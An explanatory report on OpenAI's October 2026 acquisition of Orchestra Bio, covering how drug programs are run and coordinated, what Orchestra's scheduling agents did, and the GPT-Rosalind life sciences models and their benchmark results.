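# OpenAI's acquisition of Orchestra Bio

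## How a drug is developed and why the work is hard to coordinate

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced on October 20, 2026, that it had acquired Orchestra Bio, a startup whose AI agents track and coordinate the work of drug development. Orchestra's team and technology are to join Rosalind, OpenAI's brand for its life sciences models and tools.

Orchestra makes software that pharmaceutical and biotechnology (biopharma) companies use to run drug programs. A drug program is all the work on one candidate medicine, from discovery to approval. Several organizations share this work, which usually takes more than a decade, and most programs fail.

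### From target to approval

A drug program starts with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers look for compounds that change what the target does, then chemically modify the best ones until they have a candidate, a compound that seems potent and safe enough for serious testing.

In the preclinical stage, researchers test the candidate's toxicity and its effect on the disease in cell cultures, organoids (small lab-grown tissues) and animals, according to *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery*. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this stage takes 31 months and that 68% of candidates go on to human trials. Its figures cover 2000 to 2018 and draw on FDA databases, published studies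 and thousands of negotiated trial contracts.

Manufacturing work runs alongside. Chemists who made a few grams in a laboratory have to show that a plant can make larger lots the same way every time, under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines. Each lot needs batch release, the formal decision that it meets its specification and may be used. Technicians also store samples at controlled temperature and humidity and test them at set intervals to learn how long the drug keeps. This testing can't be hurried, because a twelve-month stability result requires twelve months of storage.

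The sponsor, the company responsible for the program, then combines the animal results, the manufacturing data and the plan for the first trial in an investigational new drug application (IND). The sponsor must submit the IND to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in a US trial, and the trial may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days.

Phase 1 trials give the drug to about 20 to 80 people, mainly to learn about safety and dose. Phase 2 trials enroll 100 to 300 people and provide the first substantial evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials compare it with existing treatments in larger groups. Sertkaya and colleagues found a mean of 630 patients per Phase 3 trial and about three such trials per program. If the drug still appears safe and effective, the sponsor applies to the FDA for approval.

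The table compares older estimates for the trial phases with more recent figures. The newer durations cover 2011 to 2020 and come from an earlier report quoted in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (Nuijten and van Gelder, 2026). The newer success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from the data company Citeline, as reported in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* "Success" means that a drug moves on to the next stage or, in the last row, wins approval.

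| Stage | Duration, Sertkaya and colleagues | Duration, Nuijten and van Gelder | Success, Sertkaya and colleagues | Success, Norstella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical study | 31 months | n/a | 68% | n/a |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | 28 months | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 34 months | 43 months | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | 40 months | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 months | 16 months | 88% | 92% |

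Multiplying the older success rates together gives a candidate entering preclinical study an 8.5% chance of approval and a drug entering phase 1 a 12.5% chance. On Citeline's newer data, the chance from phase 1 is only 6.7%. Phase 2 lowers the odds most in both sets. The overall rate also varies widely by field of medicine. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at 4.1% for cancer drugs and 17.8% for blood disorders. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* gives a much lower figure, under 1% for products in preclinical research, probably because it starts counting earlier, before a company has settled on one candidate.

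These odds raise the cost of each approval. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that a company spends an average of $172.7 million in cash on an approved drug, in 2018 dollars, before counting failures. To include failures, they divided the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage reaches the market. Preclinical work, for example, costs $11.8 million per candidate, but at 8.5% odds a company pays for about twelve candidates per approval, or some $139 million. The total across all stages is $515.8 million. They then added the return investors could have earned elsewhere while waiting, at 11% a year after inflation, and reached $879.3 million. That forgone return makes up about $364 million of the total, or 41%, which largely explains why a sponsor would pay for anything that brings an approval forward.

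Other estimates are much higher. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* cites one of $2.56 billion, which also includes the costs of failures and capital. Sertkaya and colleagues used trial contracts, while most earlier studies relied on totals that manufacturers reported.

### Does it take 10 to 15 years?

According to OpenAI's announcement, a drug takes an average of roughly 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval. Adding up the durations in the table would overstate the total because stages overlap. In the data of Sertkaya and colleagues, phase 1 lasts 28 months, but phase 2 begins about 17 months after phase 1 starts. Counting from the start of each stage to the start of the next gives 117 months, or just under ten years, excluding target discovery.

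Newer data give a higher total. Nuijten and van Gelder quote 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval alone. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, reports that clinical development reached a median of 10 years in 2025. It had fallen to 8.9 years in 2024, according to Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Adding 31 months of preclinical study to IQVIA's 10 years gives about twelve and a half years, again excluding target discovery. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* measured the total more directly, from a company's first financing to FDA approval. The median was 13.5 years, though the sample was only nine companies, and the middle half ranged from 5.7 to 15.2 years.

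OpenAI's range therefore still holds, but a program that finishes at the lower end would now be fast. In its April 2026 policy paper, *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures*, the company gave 12 to 15 years. Any estimate also depends on which stage it counts from. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 8 years from the first clinical trial to approval, and 36 years from the start of research on the underlying technology.

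### Who does the work, and who sees the schedule

Few sponsors do all of this themselves. A contract research organization (CRO) runs laboratory studies or clinical trials for a fee. A contract development and manufacturing organization (CDMO) develops the process for making a drug and then manufactures it. How much a sponsor outsources depends mostly on its size. A large pharmaceutical company has its own laboratories and plants and buys extra capacity or special skills, while a small biotech may have neither and outsource nearly everything except decision-making. One supplier can handle much of the work. IQVIA, for example, sells development planning, trials from phase 1 through phase 4 (studies after approval) and regulatory submissions.

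Each of these parties knows about its own part of the work. The CRO running the animal studies knows when its report will be ready, the CDMO knows when it has a free slot on its production line, and the clinics know how many patients have enrolled. The sponsor's finance department knows what the company has spent, but often about a month late. The sponsor has a right to all this information, but it arrives at different times and in different forms, and somebody has to put it together by hand.

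The records take many forms. Study reports can run to hundreds of pages, and a single sentence that affects the schedule may be anywhere in them. Batch records document how a plant made each lot, and stability data accumulate in tables for years. Contracts fix what a CRO or CDMO must deliver and when, and amendments change those terms. Budgets and invoices sit in accounting software. The overall plan is often in a spreadsheet or slide deck that a project manager updates from emails and calls, so it is out of date whenever the manager hasn't yet heard a supplier's news. OpenAI's announcement also describes teams that depend on disconnected systems. Orchestra wrote in its company listing for a trade event, Why Summits' *Orchestra Bio* (2025), that reading reports to judge progress and comparing spending with the budget took up weeks of manual effort. Orchestra was describing a market it sells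 to, but those tasks are real.

Project planners use the critical path and slack to tell when late news matters. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest date a project can finish. Slack is how long a task can slip without moving that date.

In an invented and much simplified example, an animal toxicity study before a first trial takes six months, and its report takes two more. Making the trial batch takes seven months, and testing it for release takes three. The sponsor needs both results for the IND, which takes two months to write, and the FDA then has 30 days to review it. Manufacturing takes longer than the toxicity work, so the trial can start after 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 months, and the toxicity work has two months of slack. The trial still starts on time if the toxicity report is six weeks late, but it starts six weeks late if the batch fails a test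 and the repair takes six weeks. If the toxicity report is three months late, toxicology takes eleven months and becomes the critical path, so the trial starts a month late and manufacturing has a month of slack.

In that last case, the CRO knows only that its report is late, and the CDMO may continue paying overtime to meet a date that no longer matters. Only someone who has both schedules and keeps them up to date can see what has happened.

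### Three reasons a program takes long

Biology and patient follow-up account for much of the time. Sertkaya and colleagues' data show that phase 3 lasts 58 months for cancer drugs and 33 for drugs against infections. Researchers can often tell within weeks whether an infection has cleared, but they may have to wait years to learn whether cancer patients live longer. Better planning cannot shorten that wait. It is less clear how much planning can speed up enrollment. Patients with a rare disease are scarce however well a trial is planned, but O'Dwyer ties progress to the capacity of the clinics and how early sponsors involve them. O'Dwyer reports that enrollment times rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025.

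Required regulatory review also adds time. The FDA has 30 days to review the IND, and the final review averages 16 months in the table. OpenAI's April paper gives a lower figure for the agency's own review time, 9.9 months, down from 26.6 in 1992. A sponsor can avoid some delay by filing a complete application. Regulators can also shorten the clinical development that comes before the final review. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that rare-disease drugs in the FDA's breakthrough or fast-track programs spent a median of 7.2 years in clinical development, compared with 8.2 for the rest, although drugs that qualify for such programs may differ in other ways.

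The remaining waiting comes from poor coordination, such as when a plant slot goes unused because a contract is unsigned, or a trial cannot open because nobody ordered the drug supply in time. The best public hint of its size is the gap between one trial and the next, which grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). O'Dwyer blames late decisions about which drugs to pursue, badly matched resources and teams that were not ready. He works for a company that sells help with these problems. Some of the gap is also useful time in which a sponsor analyzes results, consults regulators or raises money.

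*Convoke* (2025), by the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, goes further, claiming that nearly half of a drug's timeline commonly goes to "white space" outside the laboratory. It gives no source and counts time spent drafting documents as well as idle time. The firm was also announcing its investment in a startup that sells software for this work. Nobody has cleanly measured how much waiting better coordination would remove. Even a perfect measurement would not show how much sooner a drug would be ready, because waiting delays a drug only if it falls on the critical path.

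### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program that uses tools and data to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. It is built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. A person gives the agent a goal, and the developer gives it a list of tools, such as a search of the company's files or a query to its accounting system. The model writes out which tool to use and with what input, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done or the agent needs human input. Unlike a conventional script, which follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, an agent can choose its next step after reading a document that nobody formatted for it. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) lists monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting potential delays among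 the tasks that scientists can hand to Orchestra's agents. In the invented example above, an agent might read the CRO's email about the late toxicity report, find the task in the plan, recalculate the start of the trial and alert the project manager the same day. It might also misread the email and introduce an error into a plan that appears up to date.

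## Orchestra Bio and its agents, 2022 to 2026

Ashoka Rajendra started Orchestra Bio in San Francisco in October 2022 and ran it as chief executive. Rajendra had worked at Benchling, which makes software for laboratory scientists to record experiments and share data. Orchestra managed the schedules, budgets and suppliers around experiments, and left the experiments themselves to products like Benchling's. A company profile on the job site Simplify names Andy Xu alongside Rajendra, apparently as a co-founder. Simplify gives the founding year as 2022, but Built In's profile, *Orchestra*, gives 2021.

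Orchestra Bio has no connection with Orchestra BioMed, a Nasdaq-listed medical device company. Orchestra BioMed makes a balloon that releases a drug inside narrowed arteries. According to Quiver Quantitative, the company planned to test the device in 740 patients at 75 US centers.

### Money, staff and customers

Orchestra avoided publicity until August 2025, by which time it had raised about $20 million. The fullest account of its investors is AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026), from a site that summarizes other outlets' news. It lists 8VC, Definition Capital, Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz in the seed round, the first sizable investment. Atria joined later, and 8VC and Andreessen Horowitz invested again. a16z's *Jay Rughani*, Andreessen Horowitz's page on the partner who leads its health technology investments, confirms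 that Orchestra is one of them. Simplify mentions debt financing in 2026 but gives no amount.

The company stayed small. Simplify cites an estimate that it had 20 staff by July 2026, up 18% in a quarter, which implies about 17 three months earlier. Built In also counts 17. Simplify warns that drug makers buy software slowly, that 20 people cannot serve every kind of customer, and that Microsoft, Smartsheet or Benchling could add similar features to products that customers already have. That competition would have included a former employer of Rajendra's.

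Much less is public about who used the product. Simplify repeats a claim that Orchestra had pilots and dozens of "design partners" before the general release. Design partners help shape an unfinished product by trying it, often paying little or nothing, so Orchestra may have had few paying customers or none. Orchestra also had a partnership with MBC BioLabs, which rents laboratory space to young biotech companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. Such companies typically outsource most of their work and have few project managers.

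The program for Luma's *Agents for R&D*, an evening event in Boston, lists Rajendra as a speaker alongside managers from Accent Therapeutics, Nimbus Therapeutics, Pheon Therapeutics and Metaphore Bio. It doesn't mention any of these companies using Orchestra. The speakers were to demonstrate agents and explain how they had built them, so that guests could try the ideas at their own companies. If biotechs could build useful agents themselves, Orchestra also had to compete with in-house tools.

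### Why Orchestra expected demand to grow

Orchestra argued that outsourcing and AI both increase the need for coordination. The claim about outsourcing is easy to accept, because every handoff to a supplier needs a contract, a delivery date and someone to notice when the date changes. More handoffs also make a delay more likely. If each handoff has a 90% chance of happening on time (an invented figure) and the chances are independent, three in a row will all be on time 73% of the time, and six only 53%. A sponsor can avoid some handoffs by giving several steps to one large supplier, but it then has to trust that supplier to coordinate them.

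The argument about AI is more speculative. Suppose a stage of development consists of 12 months of work and 4 months of waiting for decisions, contracts and free slots. If AI tools halve the working time, the stage takes 10 months instead of 16, and waiting rises from 25% of the total to 40%. *Threat From Within*, in the trade publication Clinical Leader, similarly argues that as AI and the FDA both get faster, a company's own slowness in making decisions that involve several departments may become its biggest bottleneck.

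But the waiting in that example still takes four months. AI has made the wait more noticeable and perhaps more worth fixing, without adding any coordination work. That work would grow only if AI also gave companies more candidates to develop at once, so that the same managers had more plans to keep up to date and more programs competing for the same production slots. This could well happen, but it would take a while to affect the later stages of development, which a candidate found this year may not reach for several years.

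### From planning software to agents

Orchestra first sold a planning tool. Built In calls it an "R&D management system" that life sciences companies use to plan, manage and carry out drug programs. According to Simplify, the product kept research plans, finances, hiring and experiment tracking in one place, and let a biotech share data and project management with its CROs and CDMOs. It could also model scenarios, according to the job site Hotfix, which means changing an assumption in the plan and seeing the effect on dates and costs.

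People have to keep a tool like this up to date, as they did with the spreadsheet it replaced. The same is true of conventional project portfolio management (PPM) software, which companies use to track many projects at once.

By October 2025 Orchestra was promising that its software would do some of the updating. In its listing for a PPM conference in Boston, published by Why Summits, Orchestra contrasted the product with tools that "only organize work". Customers would still make the plan together, but the software would then track progress against it "autonomously". For the Luma event, Orchestra described itself as a company that "builds and deploys agents" to help manage research programs and operations. "Deploys" may mean that its staff set up agents for each customer, which would take more labor than selling subscriptions. By the time of the sale, Mills was describing a platform on which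 scientists delegate tasks to agents.

It is hard to tell how much of this change was in the product and how much was in the marketing. Many software companies started calling their features agents in these years, and the job-site profiles with the older wording are undated, so they do not establish when the change took place. Still, the 2025 listing includes tasks that ordinary planning software could not do. The main one is reading a scientific report and judging whether a program has reached a milestone, which requires a language model or something close to one.

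### What the agents read

Orchestra's listing names scientific reports and accounting systems as inputs. Simplify's profile suggests that the platform also held hiring plans and experiment records. Emails, batch records and contracts would be useful too, but Orchestra's public descriptions do not show that the agents could read them.

Orchestra uses the accounting link to compare actual spending with the budget, which it calls variance analysis. Spending alone is a poor guide to whether a project is in trouble. For example, a hypothetical toxicity study might have a budget of $600,000 spread evenly over six months. If invoices total $400,000 after three months instead of the planned $300,000, the study may be over budget, or the CRO may be ahead of schedule and have billed for work already done.

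Project managers settle this by putting a value on the completed work. If the CRO has finished two-thirds of the study, that work was worth $400,000 in the budget, so spending is on budget and the study is a month ahead. If it has finished only half, the work was worth $300,000 and the sponsor has overspent by $100,000. The invoices are in the accounting system, but the share of work completed is in the CRO's progress report. A system that reads both can tell the two cases apart, which is probably the best argument for connecting the accounting system to the progress reports. However, misreading a progress report can then cause a false alarm about overspending.

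The listing also describes a store of company knowledge that can answer strategic questions "instantly". A manager might ask why the company rejected a supplier two years ago. Such systems usually search the company's documents for relevant passages and give them to a language model along with the question, so the quality of the answer depends on what the search finds. If it finds the March version of a plan but misses the June version, the model will give a fluent answer that is out of date.

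### How a document changes a plan

Hotfix mentions that the platform connected scientific work, finances and dependencies. A dependency is a rule that one task cannot start until another has finished. Orchestra has not published how it stores these rules, but planning software generally gives each task a duration and a list of the tasks it depends on. The earliest date a task can finish is then

earliest finish = latest finish among the tasks it depends on + its own duration.

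The software applies this rule from the first task to the last, and the final result is the earliest date the project can end. When one duration changes, it repeats the calculation. This doesn't require AI, and planners have used computers for it since the late 1950s. The same calculation makes scenarios easy to model, because the software can copy the plan, change one number and compare the two end dates.

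Updating the plan correctly is harder than recalculating the schedule. If a CRO writes that it has extended the recovery period of a rat study by two weeks, an agent has to recognize that this affects the schedule, find the right task, decide whether the two weeks are in addition to the planned duration or already included in it, and change the number. Finding the task can be difficult because the CRO may use its own reference number for the study and the finance department a purchase order number, while the project plan lists it as "28-day rat tox". If the company is running two rat studies, the agent may update the wrong one, and the schedule will be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

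A careful design would leave the arithmetic to ordinary code and use the language model only to interpret the document. It would also attach to each change the sentence that prompted it, so that a project manager could check the change in a few seconds. Orchestra may have done both. It has not said which language models it used, how its agents matched documents to tasks, or how often the matches were wrong. Hotfix lists some of its programming tools and cloud services (TypeScript, React, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud), but thousands of web applications use the same ones.

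### What the agents propose and what people decide

According to AiSeek, Orchestra's agents followed project timelines, gathered background material and assessed possible courses of action, while researchers and project managers made the final decisions. This fits the 2025 listing, which describes only progress tracking as autonomous. For example, an agent might conclude that a study will be late, compare two ways to recover the time and recommend one, and a person would then choose.

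That leaves much open about what an agent may do without asking. It might only send an alert. It might change the shared plan, which other departments use to book staff and order supplies. It might email a CDMO to ask about free production slots, and the CDMO might mistake the email for a commitment. A person formally makes the decision in all three cases, but the consequences of a mistake get worse with each one. Orchestra's public descriptions do not show which of these actions its agents could take without asking, or whether customers could set the limits themselves.

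Orchestra's stated mission is to reduce the operational complexity of drug development, and the benefits promised in Hotfix's profile are lower operational risk and faster, more reliable progress for treatments of cancer and neurodegeneration. These broad marketing claims come without before-and-after figures from a customer. A planning tool might well bring such benefits, but the tasks in the 2025 listing are better evidence of what the product did.

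### A failed batch

Suppose a manufacturing batch fails in the middle of a drug program. This example and its durations are invented to show what an agent could contribute.

A company is preparing a clinical trial. Its CDMO needs 8 weeks to manufacture the drug, 4 to test it, 6 to fill and label the vials and 2 to ship them to the clinics, so the supply will be ready in week 20. The regulatory work runs at the same time and takes 22 weeks, so the trial can start in week 22 and the supply has two weeks of slack.

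In week 8 the batch fails. The CDMO can make another, but only after a 4-week wait for a production slot.

| | Original plan | Repeat after 4-week wait | Repeat at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed batch | n/a | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Wait for a slot | n/a | 4 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Manufacture | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Testing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Filling and labelling | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
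| Shipping | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Supply ready | week 20 | week 32 | week 28 |
| Regulatory work done | week 22 | week 22 | week 22 |
| Trial starts | week 22 | week 32 | week 28 |
| Delay | none | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |

The failure delays the supply path by 12 weeks, but the trial starts only 10 weeks late because the schedule has two weeks of slack. Removing the wait cuts the trial's delay to 6 weeks. Coordination can't shorten that much further, because the CDMO still has to make the drug again.

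Whether anyone can remove the wait depends on its cause. If the CDMO is waiting for a raw material with a long delivery time, an agent can report the delay but not shorten it. If the production line is full, another customer might give up a slot, or the sponsor might pay for one. The most avoidable wait is one the sponsor causes. If the CDMO will not reserve a slot until the sponsor confirms the order, and the CDMO's message goes unread for a week, the trial starts 11 weeks late instead of 10. An agent that spots the message the same day avoids the extra week.

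The new plan also changes how urgent other work is. Because the supply arrives in week 32, the regulatory work has 10 weeks of slack, and the company can stop paying overtime for it. The clinics need to know that they will not treat patients in week 22. An agent with access to the whole plan could list these consequences within minutes, while a project manager might need several days of calls to find them all.

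It could also miss one. In the example, the regulatory filing does not depend on this batch. If the company had planned to include the batch's test results in its IND, the filing would be late too, and the trial might start even later than week 32. The software would calculate this correctly only if someone had entered the dependency in the plan. An experienced regulatory specialist would probably ask about it straight away.

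The next table divides up the work that follows the failure.

| Step | What an agent could do | What needs expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Find it in the CDMO's message and alert the team | Confirming that the result is real and not a testing error |
| Revising the schedule | Update the plan and show the new start date | Checking for dependencies that the plan lacks |
| Finding the cause | Collect batch records and reports of similar failures | Working out what went wrong |
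| Dealing with the failed batch | Find the relevant specification and procedures | Deciding whether to reject it or reprocess it |
| Booking a repeat | Compare slots, prices and contract terms, and draft a request | Deciding when to repeat, and what to pay |
| Telling others | Draft messages to clinics and suppliers | Approving promises about new dates |

Waiting four weeks to repeat the batch gives chemists time to find out why it failed. An agent that tried only to minimize the delay would recommend starting at once. Suppose an immediate repeat has a 50% chance of working because nobody yet understands the problem, while a repeat after four weeks of investigation has a 90% chance. Suppose also that a second failure would lead to a 4-week investigation and a third batch that works.

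An immediate repeat then gives the company a 50% chance of a 6-week delay and a 50% chance of an 18-week delay, for an average of 12 weeks. Waiting gives it a 90% chance of a 10-week delay and a 10% chance of a 22-week delay, for an average of 11.2 weeks. Waiting is slightly faster on average and puts far fewer batches at risk. An immediate repeat becomes faster on average if its chance of working is above about 57%. An agent can do this calculation as well as anyone, but the 50% estimate has to come from people who know the chemistry, and they may not be very sure of it in the week after a failure.

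The company could also save time by filling and labeling the vials while the tests on the new batch are still running, and keeping them in quarantine until the results arrive. With an immediate repeat, the supply would be ready in week 24 and the trial would start only 2 weeks late. If the batch failed the tests, the company would have to throw away the filled vials as well as the drug. A scheduling agent could easily find this option, because it removes just one dependency from the plan. The manufacturer's quality staff would have to decide whether that dependency was there for a good reason.

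## OpenAI's Rosalind suite in 2026

OpenAI plans to add Orchestra's agents to Rosalind, its suite of products for the earliest part of drug development. Rosalind helps scientists choose targets, analyze experimental data and decide which experiment to run next. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind* product page, the suite combines GPT-Rosalind, a language model with extra training in the life sciences, and Rosalind Workbench, where scientists run analyses and inspect the results.

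### From the first model to GPT-Rosalind-6

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA, on April 16, 2026. At first only approved enterprise customers in the US could use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). They used it through ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects Codex to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Anyone could use the plugin with OpenAI's ordinary models.

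The second version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, came out on June 3. OpenAI made it by further training GPT-5.5, then its flagship general model, on life sciences data (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The company opened access to eligible organizations outside the US and added a plugin for next-generation sequencing (NGS), the standard way to read large amounts of DNA or RNA.

On September 11 the model left research preview, a trial stage that began in April. Published prices took effect on October 5. Customers pay in credits or by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, depending on their contract. On October 15, in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, OpenAI announced free access for some university laboratories.

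The latest model came out ten days after the Orchestra deal, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is dated October 30. Only a limited set of approved organizations can use the model, and they can keep using the June version for existing work, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Workbench is still in research preview.

### One research task, step by step

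In June, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* demonstrated how the parts fit together. In the demonstration, a scientist searches DNA that tumors have shed into the blood for mutations that could guide cancer treatment. The search leads to KRAS G12C, a mutation in the gene for a protein that switches cell growth on and off. G12C means that the protein's twelfth building block has changed from glycine to cysteine, which tends to leave growth switched on. Approved drugs such as sotorasib work by attaching to that cysteine.

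The scientist starts in Codex with records that other software has extracted from the sequencing data. The NGS plugin turns them into an interactive notebook, which shows the mutations that recur, those found in only a small share of the DNA, and how each changes between samples. KRAS G12C stands out, so the scientist looks at it more closely.

The research plugin then searches outside sources for what scientists know about the target, the drugs that block it and how tumors become resistant to them. It attaches the sources to its findings. In viewers built into Codex, the scientist can look at position 12 in the protein sequence, compare it with the same position in related proteins, and rotate a three-dimensional model to see the pocket where a drug binds. The demonstration ends with a list of possible next steps, and an expert can go back and check each earlier step.

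As with other agents, the language model chooses the tools and ordinary software runs them. The plugins supply connections to databases and instructions for common tasks. The model can run a targeted analysis on files that stay in the customer's storage, so it doesn't need to read all of a large dataset. This also makes the work easier to check, because a script the model writes will give the same result each time someone runs it on the same data, even though the model itself can give different answers to the same question.

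Workbench packages these tools for scientists who don't want to assemble them themselves. At launch it had guided workflows for checking the quality of raw sequencing files and for measuring gene activity, either averaged over a tissue sample or cell by cell. The user approves the analysis plan before the software runs it. Workbench doesn't require access to GPT-Rosalind, so a scientist could follow much of the KRAS demonstration with one of OpenAI's general models.

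The demonstration is convincing evidence that the model can save time, but weaker evidence that it can find something new, because KRAS G12C is among the best-known mutations in cancer research and any competent specialist would have noticed it in the list.

### The tests at launch

In April, OpenAI reported results from a test with Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies. One task was to predict how well RNA sequences would perform a function, and the other was to write new sequences that would perform it well. Dyno supplied unpublished sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best of ten submissions ranked above the experts' 95th percentile on prediction and around their 84th on writing sequences.

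Taking the best of ten submissions makes a large difference. If each independent submission were no better than that of a randomly chosen expert, the best of ten would still land at or above the 93rd percentile about half the time, because the chance that all ten fall below it is 0.93^10, or 48%. By that standard, the prediction result is only slightly better than typical, and the writing result is worse than typical.

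The comparison may be too harsh on GPT-Rosalind. Ten submissions from one model are probably more alike than the work of ten experts, so the best of them owes less to luck, and some experts may also have had several attempts. It also matters whether the model picked its best submission before seeing the scores, as a scientist would have to, or OpenAI picked it afterwards, which is unclear from the announcement. The test shows that GPT-Rosalind could sometimes match good specialists on a narrow task, but not how often.

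Results on public benchmarks were more modest. LABBench2 has eleven kinds of research task, such as finding papers, querying databases and designing laboratory protocols. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model, on six of them. It improved most on designing the DNA pieces and enzymes for cloning, the routine work of copying a gene into another piece of DNA. OpenAI also reported the best published score on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis.

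### The June benchmarks

For the June model OpenAI reported results on four benchmarks of its own:

- MedChemBench covers medicinal chemistry, the work of turning a molecule into a usable drug. Its tasks include reading chemical structures, predicting potency and toxicity, and planning how to make a compound.
- GeneBench gives an agent realistic data from genomics and related fields and asks it to plan and carry out a long analysis, including quality checks and corrections.
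- LifeSciBench draws on six areas of research work, from handling evidence to communicating results.
- LabWorkBench tests whether a model can predict how a change to a laboratory protocol affects the experiment. It uses changes that real scientists have made.

The scores below are the share of tasks that each model got right on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Change in tokens used | Advertised gain per token |
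|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 | −7.2% | 18.0% |
| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 | −31.1% | 53.7% |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 | +3.3% | 4.42% |
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 | −5.3% | 19.6% |

The last column comes from the Rosalind product page, where OpenAI presents the results as increases in "performance per token". The figures match the June scores divided by the average number of tokens the model wrote. On GeneBench, for example, 21.6 divided by 16,721 tokens is 53.7% more than 20.4 divided by 24,270. Shorter answers save money for customers who pay by the token, if the price per token is the same. But a reader who sees only the 53.7% could easily miss that the model's score rose by 1.2 percentage points and that the model still failed almost four in five tasks.

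The small GeneBench gain may also be due to chance. The system card gives neither the number of tasks in these benchmarks nor a margin of error. If a benchmark had 500 tasks, a score near 21% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than the GeneBench gain. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for the 7.4-point gain on LabWorkBench. LabWorkBench uses proprietary data, which keeps the answers out of the models' training but also stops outsiders from checking the result.

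Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem" because a good answer is hard both to produce and to verify. In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Jiao explained that OpenAI had outside experts write the grading criteria and other experts check them, then used GPT-5.5 to grade the answers. OpenAI describes LifeSciBench as "externally expert-judged", although a language model applied the experts' criteria.

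The scores may still be accurate, since a detailed list of criteria leaves a grader little discretion, but GPT-5.5 might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Such a bias would matter more for OpenAI's claim that GPT-Rosalind also beat Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on LifeSciBench than for the table, which compares two closely related models. Buntz points out that the ranking left out Anthropic's Claude models. Jiao said that OpenAI would put parts of the three benchmarks other than LabWorkBench on independent leaderboards, where other companies could test their models.

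### Have general models caught up?

The June scores are outdated because they compare GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with a general model that OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6 and then GPT-6.2, and they do not cover GPT-Rosalind-6. That model's addendum has sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life sciences research, but none on LabWorkBench, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 made its largest gain.

General models have probably passed at least some of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's June scores, because the margins were small. Even in June, it trailed GPT-5.5 on three of the six biology and chemistry tests that OpenAI used to measure skills someone could misuse. OpenAI's summary mentions only one of the three, a set of questions about failed virology experiments. The gaps on the other two were under one point. GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that gets roughly ten times as much computing power per answer, beat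 GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of the six.

On November 24, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. For five different targets, laboratory tests found evidence that the designs attached as intended. Protein design was one of the fields for which OpenAI had built a specialized model in April.

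OpenAI now also tests its general models on harder biological questions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test called Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results contributed by seven academics. Given an experiment and a hypothesis, the model estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. This is closer to what a drug company wants to know than most benchmark questions, but 21 results are too few to tell two good models apart.

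On November 6 OpenAI introduced another public test, BioBasicsBench, with 100 tasks on raw experimental data and everyday laboratory work. Two weeks later it published a paper on MedChemBench, along with *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, which should let outsiders properly examine at least one of the June benchmarks.

A specialized model may remain useful even if a general one matches its scores. GPT-Rosalind answers questions that a general model might refuse for safety reasons. That could matter more to some biologists than a few points on a benchmark.

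### Nearly 2,000 agents on one dataset

The day after the Orchestra announcement, OpenAI published *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, a study that tested GPT-Rosalind on real research data. OpenAI did the study with Scripps Research, a nonprofit institute in California, and PerturbAI, a biotech company. OpenAI and PerturbAI had worked together for about a year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

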